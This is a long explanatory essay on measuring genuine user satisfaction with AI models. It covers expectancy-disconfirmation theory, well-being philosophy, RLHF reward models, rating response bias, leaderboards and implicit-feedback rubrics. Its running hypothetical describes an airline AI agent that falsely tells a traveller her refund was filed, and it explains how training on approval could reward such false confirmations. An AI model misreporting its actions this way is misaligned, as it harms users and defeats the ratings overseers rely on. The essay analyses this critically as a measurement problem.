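# Measuring whether people are genuinely satisfied with an AI model

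## What would it mean to measure genuine satisfaction?

User satisfaction is a person's own favourable judgement of something they have used. Companies that build AI models measure it using star ratings, survey answers, votes between two responses, and logs of what users do after a conversation. They use the results to decide which version of a model to release, and often to train the next one. Consumer researchers have studied the same judgement since the 1970s, for products and services such as cars and flu jabs, and much of their theory also applies to AI. One difficulty is greater with AI, because a language model both provides the service and describes it, and the user often has no other information to judge it by.

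Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and she asks for a refund in its chat window. The AI agent there (a language model that can look up bookings and act on them) apologises and says that it has filed the refund and that £240 will reach her card within ten days. She thanks it and gives it five stars, unaware that it never filed the refund.

Her five stars could reflect several things. She felt relief when the reply appeared, a momentary pleasure that had probably faded by dinner. She also judged that she was satisfied, which is what the survey button is meant to record, and she could have made that judgement without feeling relief. According to a textbook outline from McGraw-Hill, satisfaction often comes with hardly any emotion. For example, some car owners report fairly high satisfaction but no strong feelings about the car.

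A preference is comparative, so it can exist without satisfaction. People often pick the less bad of two useless answers. If the airline had shown her a second reply, which said that the agent could not file refunds and linked to a five-minute form, she would probably have picked the first. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Her pick would show the disposition, but whether it showed anything more would depend on what she knew.

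She has not received the benefit, which is the £240 refund. Benefit looks simple to measure here because a database records refunds. In other cases, a completed task can still leave people without what they needed. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users with varied needs, includes cases where the program and worked answer are correct but the explanation of the step the user wanted to understand is wrong. Task success, meaning that an independent check finds the task complete, is therefore also a stand-in for benefit, though usually a closer one than a rating.

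### Satisfaction depends on what people expected

Suppose the refund does arrive, on day ten. A customer who had heard that refunds take two days will grumble, and one who expected to wait six weeks will be delighted, even though both get the same amount on the same day.

Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) gave consumer research its standard account of satisfaction, known as expectancy disconfirmation. People notice the gap between how they expected a product to perform and how they think it did perform. A better result than they expected (positive disconfirmation) raises satisfaction, and a worse one lowers it. In Oliver's model, satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the gap, and in turn affects people's attitudes and their intention to buy. He tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu inoculation,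 and the results supported it both for people who were inoculated and for people who were not.

The marketing article *Attaining Satisfaction* explains that, on this model, two customers whose expectations were met should also be equally satisfied, even if one got far more than the other. But it questions whether people apply the formula so mechanically, since context can change the standard they compare against.

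A linear version, simplified for illustration, shows where expectation enters. Let E be the expectation, P the performance as the user perceives it, and S satisfaction, with positive weights a and b:

S = aE + b(P − E) = bP + (a − b)E

The rewritten form has a performance term and an expectation term. If b is larger than a, the gap dominates, and high expectations lower the rating of the same performance. If a is larger, people pull their ratings towards what they expected (psychologists call this assimilation), and high expectations raise the rating. Expectation drops out only when a and b are equal. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, Tse and Wilton found that perceived performance also affects satisfaction directly. Adding that effect increases the weight on P but doesn't change the expectation term.

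Some of the evidence favours assimilation. A meta-analysis in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* found that consumers adjust their satisfaction ratings towards their expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with language models. Each of 162 people read a landing page for one of six GPT or Claude models, then used the model for three tasks. The page described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker member of its family. Before use, people whose page oversold the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for people whose page undersold it. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though the experiment's design gave the oversold group weaker models on average. The change in people's impressions was clearly related to whether the model had met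 their expectations, but had no detectable relation to the quality of the work they produced, as graded by GPT-5. The questionnaires asked about usefulness, ease of use and perceived intelligence, which are related to satisfaction but are not the same thing.

The size of the effect is unclear. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found correlations of only about 0.14 to 0.17 between the share of prompts that met or beat expectations and satisfaction with the whole session. The meta-analysis, by contrast, found disconfirmation and satisfaction so closely related that some questionnaires may measure the same thing twice. Even a modest effect makes it harder for a developer to compare two models, because marketing can change the score without any change to the model.

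P is also performance as the user perceives it. The traveller expected a refund and believed she had received one, so she noticed no gap. The theory explains her five-star rating, but it has no term for whether the refund was actually paid.

### Three readings of "genuine"

Her satisfaction was genuine in one sense, because she gave the five stars sincerely. There are good reasons to use the word this way. She is the authority on her own state of mind, and a developer who takes her word for it does not have to decide what is good for her. Requiring sincerity also excludes many meaningless ratings, such as stars that people click out of politeness or to close a pop-up. But it does not exclude sincere judgements that rest on a falsehood.

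On day eleven she checks her bank statement and no longer holds that judgement. This suggests a stricter reading, on which satisfaction is genuine if the person would still endorse it after some reflection and after learning the relevant facts, including how things turned out. "Genuine satisfaction" has this sense from here on. The user still makes the judgement, but she bases it on what happened rather than on a story about it. Even if she never looks at her statement, her satisfaction is not genuine, because she would lose it if she looked.

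Apparent success can be fragile in this way. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for users with different profiles. Of 800 failed cases, 56% appeared complete at delivery, and 27% still appeared complete after a check of the site's actual state.

The word "relevant" in the definition is hard to pin down. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, told participants which method had produced the messages after they had received them. Participants then revised their opinions of the messages, and the study's interpretation is that they went by how sophisticated the method sounded, not by how well the messages had worked for them. The fact they learned was true, but it arguably made their judgement worse. The definition therefore needs to cover facts that bear on what the person wanted from the exchange, and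 somebody has to decide which those are. That is easy for a refund but harder for a long conversation about whether to leave a job.

On the remaining reading, satisfaction is genuine when it is matched by real benefit. This reading is attractive because it concerns what the traveller came for, and a developer can sometimes check it without asking her. But benefit and informed endorsement can each occur without the other. If the agent had correctly told her that her fare rules allowed no refund, she might have benefited because she could stop chasing the money, yet remained annoyed with full knowledge of the facts. Someone else might get no real benefit from an evening of chatbot horoscopes, know that they are nonsense, and still happily give five stars again the next morning.

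These readings have rough counterparts in the philosophy of well-being, which asks what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the answers into the three groups that philosophers still mostly use.

Hedonism holds that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. It is the theory closest to the sincere report, but the match is loose because a satisfied customer may feel very little. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person without ever affecting her experience. But it handles deception poorly. If the traveller never notices the missing refund, a hedonist can count the pleasures that £240 would have bought as a loss to her, but not the lie itself.

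Desire theories hold that a person does well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. The traveller's wish for a refund is therefore still unfulfilled while she is typing her thanks. One problem for these theories is that people want things because of mistakes. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) addresses this by identifying a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to want. In his example, Lonnie is abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse; an informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) likewise defends the fulfilment of informed desires, where being informed includes properly appreciating what the desired thing is like. The informed reading of "genuine" borrows its structure from these accounts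 and inherits their problem. Nobody has full information, and a person who somehow acquired it might have changed so much that she could no longer speak for the original person.

According to objective theories, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theories can explain why a user who leaves a conversation happy but badly misinformed is worse off, and they apply even when people's desires are misguided. The objection is that someone has to decide which things count as good. A company would find it hard to justify overruling its customers' verdict with its own account of what is good for them, especially if that account also benefits the company.

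Of the three readings, informed endorsement best fits the word "satisfaction". A person can benefit from an answer she hates, and calling that genuine satisfaction confuses benefit with satisfaction. Benefit matters at least as much, but it is better to measure it separately.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating human preferences, even informed ones, as what AI systems should ultimately serve.

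Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, but a recorded preference includes only the ranking. The traveller would pick "your refund is filed" because she wants her money. A record that she picked reply A doesn't include that reason, and a system that generalises from many such records may just become more reassuring. Some values are also hard to trade off against one another. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and a single numerical score cannot express that.

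Preferences also change. They adapt to what is available, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued, so a customer worn down by years of bad service may come to be content with an apology. When people change their minds because they have learned something, it is reasonable to aim for their informed preferences, which is a partial solution according to the critique. Aiming for informed preferences doesn't help when values drift or an addictive environment reshapes them, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise warns that an AI system that satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting people or shaping what they come to want, and that satisfaction alone can't show which.

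A more practical problem is that the preferences a developer collects may not be about anyone's welfare. If users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, the developer learns about their enjoyment, but much less about whether they think the model should do it, all things considered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the system's role. For general assistants, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which people would have to negotiate and agree on. One obvious standard for the airline's agent is that it should not claim to have filed a refund when it hasn't. An auditor can check this without consulting the traveller.

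This is a strong case against making preferences the final goal, but a much weaker one against measuring them. In the critique, the preferences that developers collect still count as information about what people care about, and reward-based methods can work in narrow settings such as travel planning. Role standards also depend on human judgement, since people must say what a good assistant does and then judge whether a given model did it. The traveller wanted one simple thing and lacked one fact, and her case didn't involve clashing values or a slow corruption of her desires. Much of the trouble with satisfaction scores may likewise come from people lacking a relevant fact.

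### When a score measures what its name says

Developers cannot observe genuine satisfaction directly, so they use proxies, measurable things that stand in for it. The traveller's star rating, her "thank you" and the fact that she didn't come back to complain are all proxies.

A proxy can go wrong by being unreliable. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The traveller's rating is reliable, since she will still say five if asked again an hour later, and three strangers who read the transcript would probably agree with her. A score with low reliability is mostly noise. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 limits every such correlation to at most 0.8.

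High reliability doesn't guarantee that a measure is valid. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But their satisfaction ratings gave almost no information about whether the agent had done the task.

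As a measure of success, those ratings lacked construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The traveller's five stars may be a perfectly valid measure of how the traveller felt about the chat at the time, but they are not a valid measure of whether customers were helped. A developer can easily confuse the two even when every check seems to pass. When Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model score the transcripts for satisfaction, its scores correlated with the raters' own at about 0.85. A developer could validate such an automatic score against real people, find it excellent, and still not know whether anyone got a refund.

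### How approval becomes training

If scores only sat in reports, a gap of this kind would mislead managers and do little else. But developers also train models on approval, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They show people two responses to the same request and record which one each person picks. They then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a number, so that the numbers reproduce the picks. The usual assumption is that people choose the better response most of the time, and more dependably when the difference is large:

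probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two numbers. A response that scores two points higher should win about 88% of votes. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that earn high numbers, with the reward model standing in for the people. Those people are typically annotators applying criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, and not end users saying what they themselves prefer.

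Suppose that annotators see only the airline's chats. They will prefer "Your refund is on its way" to "I could not file it" nearly every time, so the fitted reward model will score it higher. The reward model doesn't take the airline's database as input, so it gives true and false confirmations the same score. Training then pushes the agent towards confirming refunds, while filing them doesn't increase its reward. The airline could fix this by adding a database check to the reward, but a condolence letter has no database to check it against.

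### Two demands on a measure

To measure genuine satisfaction, a score has to be higher when people have more of the satisfaction they would still feel if they knew the facts. This has to remain true when the users, tasks or models change. A score can track genuine satisfaction for years and then stop doing so after one of these changes.

Suppose the airline tested its star rating on an older agent. When that agent failed to file a refund, the customer saw an error message and clicked one star, so the ratings tracked refunds fairly well. When the new agent fails to file a refund, it still sends a warm, fluent confirmation. Five stars no longer mean that the customer received a refund, even though the survey question, the customers and the refund policy haven't changed. The link between ratings and results could also break if new customers use the stars differently, if the agent takes on tasks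 where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one at the time, or if the airline trains the agent on the ratings.

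## What do ratings, surveys and preference votes record?

An airline that no longer trusted its star ratings could try several other instruments. All of them collect explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose, but the questions vary.

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down button under each reply. A click records approval or disapproval of that reply, but not the reason. A thumbs down for the airline's agent may mean that it got the refund rules wrong, or that it explained them correctly and the customer hates them.

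Star ratings let customers show how good or bad they found something. Likert items, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, let them show how strongly they agree with a statement such as "The agent understood my request", usually by choosing one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Developers tend to turn the answers into numbers and average them. This treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, though customers may not have meant them to be equal. An average also hides disagreement. Fifty fives and fifty ones average three, and so do a hundred threes, but only the first set suggests that half the customers are running into a serious fault.

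### Most users never press the button

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by developers at Google. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the 372 developers in the sample clicked them on only 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

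A low response rate does little harm if the people who respond resemble those who don't. Suppose, though, that 1,000 people use the airline's agent and 700 of them are satisfied. Most satisfied customers just close the window, and only 2% of them leave a rating. Of the dissatisfied customers, 10% do. The airline receives 14 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so it sees 14 out of 44, or 32%, for an agent that satisfied 70% of its users. In general:

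positive share = p·r_s / (p·r_s + (1 − p)·r_d)

Here p is the share of users who are satisfied, and r_s and r_d are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The number of users does not appear in the formula, so a bigger sample does not correct the score. With a million users, the airline would get 14,000 positive ratings out of 44,000, which is the same wrong share with a tiny margin of error. The score can also change when satisfaction does not. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to find, and 4% of satisfied customers now click it, the positive share rises to 28 out of 58, or 48%.

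Complaints don't always dominate. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied feedback on Anthropic's model Claude, and about three quarters of the ratings from October and November 2024 were thumbs up. The ratings alone can't show what share of users were satisfied, because that depends on who responds. The share would be 75% if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, 94% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely, as in the airline example, and 38% if satisfied users were five times as likely.

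Researchers can get much better coverage by recruiting people who agree in advance to give feedback. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. This ratio of 86.5% is a cautious estimate of coverage, because one analysis could take several conversations. But recruitment may still bias the feedback, since the participants may be keener or more patient than the people who would later use the agent in their ordinary work.

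Even if users rated every conversation, their ratings would reflect only what they knew at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs up were more common than average in conversations where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief from Claude. Thumbs up were much less common where Claude seemed to have led users into actions or moral judgements that didn't fit their own values, and those users often expressed regret. Unlike most of the misinformed users, the ones who expressed regret had noticed that something was wrong.

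### Longer questionnaires

A single rating depends heavily on how a person happens to read one question. Asking several questions reduces this problem, because errors in individual answers tend to cancel out.

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, has ten statements, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). To score it, a researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5. The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores 75. Answering 5 to every statement without reading gives a score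 of 50, because the alternating wording cancels out the habit of agreeing.

None of the ten statements is about whether the system did what the person wanted. The traveller found the airline's chat simple and felt confident using it, so she might well give it a score of 95.

Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) in 2003 to predict whether people would take up a new technology. Its questionnaire includes scales for how useful and how easy to use people expect a system to be. Researchers can ask the items again in the past tense after use, for example "Using this chatbot increased my productivity". The answer records what the person believes about her productivity, and timing her work might give a different result. Adding items doesn't correct for an influence, such as an advertisement, that pushes all the answers in the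 same direction.

### What people heard beforehand

Morabito and colleagues used both of those UTAUT scales in their landing-page experiment, along with a scale for perceived intelligence. Their design separated what a model could do from what people had heard about it. They tested three models of increasing capability from each of two families, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They paired each model with each of the three descriptions in its family, which made 18 combinations with nine people in each. A participant could read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. The tasks were to recreate a target picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

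Each step up in the model's real capability raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the model's description had no detectable effect on quality. The description did affect people's impressions, even after they had done the tasks.

Morabito and colleagues then separately tested three factors that might explain why each person's impressions changed between the first questionnaire and the last. The coefficients below are the number of standard deviations the impression shifted for each standard deviation of the factor.

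| Candidate | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that users' ratings reflect how a response is presented at least as much as its quality, and extends this conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards.

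The randomised part of this evidence is strong because participants were assigned a page at random, so the page must have caused the gap in first impressions. The table is weaker evidence. "Expectations met" is itself a subjective rating, which participants gave on a three-point scale after each task. A participant in a generous mood will say both that the model exceeded her expectations and that it was useful, so the two answers will agree whatever the model did. The confidence scale, with items such as "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot", has the same weakness. Morabito and colleagues reply that the scales differ in format, timing and subject, so a strong link between them is informative. Those differences help, but the same person still gave both answers in the same session.

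The quality scores came from a different judge, GPT-5, and were noisy. They correlated with human raters' scores at about 0.30, roughly as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Noise like this pulls a coefficient towards zero, and with only 162 people, an estimate of 0.11 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.26. The scores were good enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of quality on impressions.

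The scales also measured impressions rather than satisfaction, and participants never chose between two models. Despite these limitations, the finding that a description affects later ratings holds, but the stronger claim that quality hardly affects ratings is not well supported. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity from raters or measuring their expectations and adjusting for them. Either precaution makes sense even if the effect is smaller than the researchers think.

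### Whether people had chosen an AI

People who seek out an AI model may have different expectations than those who end up with one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each participant a partner, told them which kind it was, and let the pair exchange messages for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people across two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

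People who chose the AI and got it were the most satisfied. They rated the conversation 1.22 points higher than people who chose the AI but got a human, and 1.30 points higher than people who chose a human and got one. People who chose a human but got the AI rated theirs 0.44 and 0.52 points higher than the same two groups. Among people who talked to the AI, those who had chosen it therefore gave ratings 0.78 points higher than those who had chosen a human. The AI's replies don't seem to explain this gap. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the transcripts, and the AI scored as equally empathic towards both groups.

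The paper's title fits the ratings of empathy, enjoyment and wanting to continue, where the AI had no clear advantage among people who had wanted a human. But it overstates the result for satisfaction. Those people were still more satisfied with the AI than either group was with a human stranger, although one of the two comparisons was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled both experiments.

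The study also doesn't show that choosing, in itself, makes people like the AI more. Participants were assigned a partner at random, but they had first chosen which one they wanted, and those who chose the AI already thought it less judgemental than a human and better at giving advice. Getting their chosen partner made no detectable difference to how people rated humans, which counts against the simple explanation that people are just pleased to get their way.

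A companion app collects ratings from people who went looking for an AI, which limits what a developer can conclude from a good score. If a hospital replaced its telephone listeners with the same model, many callers would have wanted a human, so the hospital should probably expect lower ratings for the same replies.

The conversations also changed people's preferences. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. A survey that asks users which they prefer therefore partly measures the effect of using the product.

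### How votes become a ranking

Preference votes avoid some of these problems. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Harsh and generous voters count equally, because each only picks the better reply. Hiding the models' names also helps with the problem Morabito and colleagues found, except when voters recognise a model from its style.

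To turn votes into a ranking, leaderboards use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the chance of winning. The formula for reward models in the previous section is the same one in different units. Leaderboards usually borrow their units from chess:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

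If model A has a score of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win about 64% of votes. The same formula can estimate the gap in scores from votes. If A wins 640 out of 1,000 votes against B, a gap of 100 points fits best. With many models, a program looks for the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable, so two models' scores can be compared even if no voter ever saw them together.

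This works only as far as voters' preferences fit on a single scale. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of votes. But voters might prefer A's code and C's poems, in which case the result depends on how many of them ask for poems. A leaderboard can publish separate rankings for different kinds of request, which helps as long as the categories are the ones that matter to users.

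A bigger limitation for measuring satisfaction is that the scores have no zero point. Adding 500 to every score leaves every predicted vote unchanged. People can prefer one model to another 64% of the time whether both models delight them or both annoy them. If the site has a button for it, voters can say that both replies are bad, but the formula can only count that answer as a tie. To find out whether people are satisfied, a developer has to ask them a different question.

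### Length and formatting

Voters also respond to how a reply looks. The Chatbot Arena team examined this in a 2024 post called *Does Style Matter?*, by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ × (how much longer A's reply is) + similar terms for headings, lists and bold text

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths adjusted for style, and γ is the effect of length on votes, which the program estimates from the votes along with the other parameters. If γ were 0.25 for each standard deviation of extra length, a reply one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between two equally strong models, an advantage of about 43 points on the chess scale. That could easily reorder models with close scores.

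Length mattered far more than the other features in the team's results. Some small models with long, heavily formatted replies, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction also makes it harder for developers to climb the leaderboard by training models to write longer replies.

A ranking corrected for reply length is not clearly more accurate. A longer reply may win because voters take length as a sign of effort and don't read to the end, or because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. The votes look the same in both cases. If better models also tend to write more, the correction may remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. Formatting raises a similar question, since someone following a recipe may have good reason to prefer a numbered list. Researchers could test the effect of length by showing people the same content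 at different lengths and seeing how their votes change. The correction uses votes on replies the models had already written, so it can only estimate how people would have voted if the lengths had matched.

### Changing the instrument

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six evaluation methods on the same texts, which were one good and one bad answer from each of four models. Participants judged how honest and how comprehensible the texts were. Five people rated each text out of five, another five answered yes or no to each quality criterion, five voted on pairs, and five picked the best and worst text from groups of four. Participants could also write comments, and gave an interview afterwards.

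All four scoring methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral 7B last. Votes on pairs put Luminous Base second, while the other methods put Llama 2 second. With five people per method, this difference could be chance, and Popp and colleagues say their study was too small for meaningful comparisons between models. GPT-4 had the best average, but the top-rated individual texts generally came from other models, which also wrote much worse ones. A user who can ask for another attempt might care more about the best answer than the average.

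Popp and colleagues estimated that a proper comparison of the four models would cost about €169 with marks out of five and €3,673 with votes on pairs. These estimates are rough because they calculated the sample sizes from the same tiny groups. But voting on every pair took participants about an hour, compared with 26 minutes for giving marks, and some voters said they had started skimming.

The interviews showed that nearly half of the participants had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, which was not visible in the scores. These participants saw honesty as a matter of emotion, or felt that they would need to know what the author had intended. They still gave an answer each time, and the analysis counted those answers along with the rest.

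An interview can catch this kind of confusion, but human interviewers are expensive. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built CLUE, a system in which a language model interviews people immediately after a chat. Paid online workers talked to one of six unnamed models about anything they liked, usually for about ten minutes. GPT-4o, which could see the chat, then asked whether the model had understood them, whether it had met their needs and what they would improve. It asked follow-up questions when an answer lacked detail, and also asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues discarded incomplete and careless sessions, keeping 1,206 of 1,989, and had a language model convert the conversational answers into scores of 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good).

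People's ratings differed greatly from the general opinions they gave in interviews. The average rating was 4.58 out of 5, close to the top of the scale, while general opinions averaged 1.97 out of 3, about the middle. The models also ranked differently. Llama 3.3 had the highest ratings but came fifth out of six for general opinion, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest ratings and came second.

Liu and colleagues think that people are lenient when they give a number and that the interviews come closer to their real opinions. That may be right, especially for workers who depend on good approval records themselves and may hesitate to give low ratings. But the interviews are skewed toward criticism, because they invite people to suggest improvements, and a remark like "it was fine" could be scored as mediocre even if the speaker was perfectly content. Human coders broadly agreed with the automatic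 scores, but they read the same remarks and could have made the same mistake. Equal leniency or harshness toward every model would explain the gap between the averages but not the change in the models' order, so the two methods do seem to measure different things.

In the interviews, people also gave reasons, which star ratings don't record. Many complained that the models talked too much, and Popp and colleagues likewise found that concise texts from other models beat GPT-4's wordier ones. Both findings seem to conflict with the leaderboard votes for longer replies. People may prefer longer replies when they compare two side by side but tire of them over a ten-round conversation, though neither study tested that explanation.

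CLUE would have got a glowing interview from the airline's customer, because follow-up questions can't bring out a fact that she doesn't know.

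## Can satisfaction be inferred from what users write and do?

Few users rate their conversations, but every conversation leaves a transcript and a log. Developers therefore look for implicit feedback in what users write, how many messages they send and whether they come back. They usually start with the few conversations that users rated, find which patterns correlate with high ratings, and use those patterns to score the rest.

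### Weighing success against effort

The approach is older than language models. In the 1990s, telephone systems that read out train times had to trade accuracy against speed. One system confirmed every detail and got more journeys right than a rival, but its conversations took about twice as long. Its developers could not say whether accuracy or speed mattered more. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed using customers' satisfaction to decide.

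Under their method, testers carry out set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and then answer a satisfaction survey. The researcher also records whether each task succeeded and what it cost in effort. The formula is:

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success by comparing the details the conversation arrived at (the cities and times) with those in the assigned task, correcting for lucky matches: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity to standard deviations above or below its average, so that success and costs are on the same scale. A linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the testers' survey answers.

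Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 users of two agents. Agent A gets more details right, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for agent B, but its conversations contain 27 repair utterances on average against B's 10. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so:

agent A: 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

agent B: 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.44

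Agent B scores higher even though it sends more people to the wrong train, because these imaginary users minded repairs more than errors. With so few users, the difference is not quite statistically significant. The formula's performance score is a prediction of satisfaction, so an error that users don't notice may barely affect the weights.

Walker and colleagues point out that once a developer knows the weights, it can predict satisfaction without running more surveys. But it still needs κ, which is easy to calculate only when somebody has assigned the task. κ is harder to calculate for an airline's customers, for example, because the airline doesn't know in advance what each one wants.

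They also warned against applying a formula to other agents or tasks without testing it there. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes such tests on three real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules. Formulas fitted to one system predicted ratings much better on the train system than on the voice dialler. The method also could not distinguish between groups of users.

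### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

PARADISE relies on counts of things like repairs and leaves out most of what people say. Language models made it practical to use users' wording too. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics).

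SPUR starts with conversations that users have marked thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model reads each one and lists signs in the user's messages that might explain the rating. According to a blog post by the security company Check Point, the default is three candidate signs per satisfied conversation, and every case in the original work used more than 1,000 labelled conversations. The model then merges the candidates, batch by batch, into a short rubric. *RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024) explains that the signs of satisfaction come from upvoted conversations and the signs of dissatisfaction from downvoted ones. A language model then scores new, unrated conversations against the rubric.

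SPUR lets a developer see which items produced a score, which is hard with older methods that feed a numerical summary of the text into a classifier. Lin and colleagues report that SPUR was also more accurate than those methods. But it sorts users only into satisfied and dissatisfied, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat scores near zero as neutral to compare it with a newer method that also recognises neutral users. The labels in that comparison count users as satisfied when the system resolves their queries and achieves their goals, so task success is part of the definition of satisfaction.

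*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's rubric and applied it to 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. The adapted rubric has nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise and learning something, and nine of dissatisfaction, including asking for a revision, pointing out an error and complaining about missing detail. GPT-4 found a sign of either kind in only about 12.8% of the conversations. Signs of dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447.

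That doesn't mean dissatisfied users outnumbered satisfied ones by more than two to one, because someone who wants a paragraph rewritten has to say so, while someone happy with it can copy it and leave. The 87% who left no sign could have been satisfied, dissatisfied or indifferent.

GPT-4's labels agreed reasonably well with those of expert annotators, about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. But the experts, like GPT-4, were reading other people's conversations. They could confirm that a message contained a complaint more easily than they could know how satisfied its writer was.

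A rubric can also fail when applied to a different service. In customer service, a request to revise an answer usually means something went wrong, but it may be a normal part of using a writing tool. And any such rubric would give a high score to the airline's traveller, who said thank you and left, because an LLM judge can match human satisfaction ratings and still miss a failed task.

### Different users, different ratings

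Using a single rubric means assuming that the same things satisfy everyone. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that modelling all users together tends to suppress minority preferences. If most customers like short answers, a shared model will learn to give short answers high scores, even when the user wanted every step explained.

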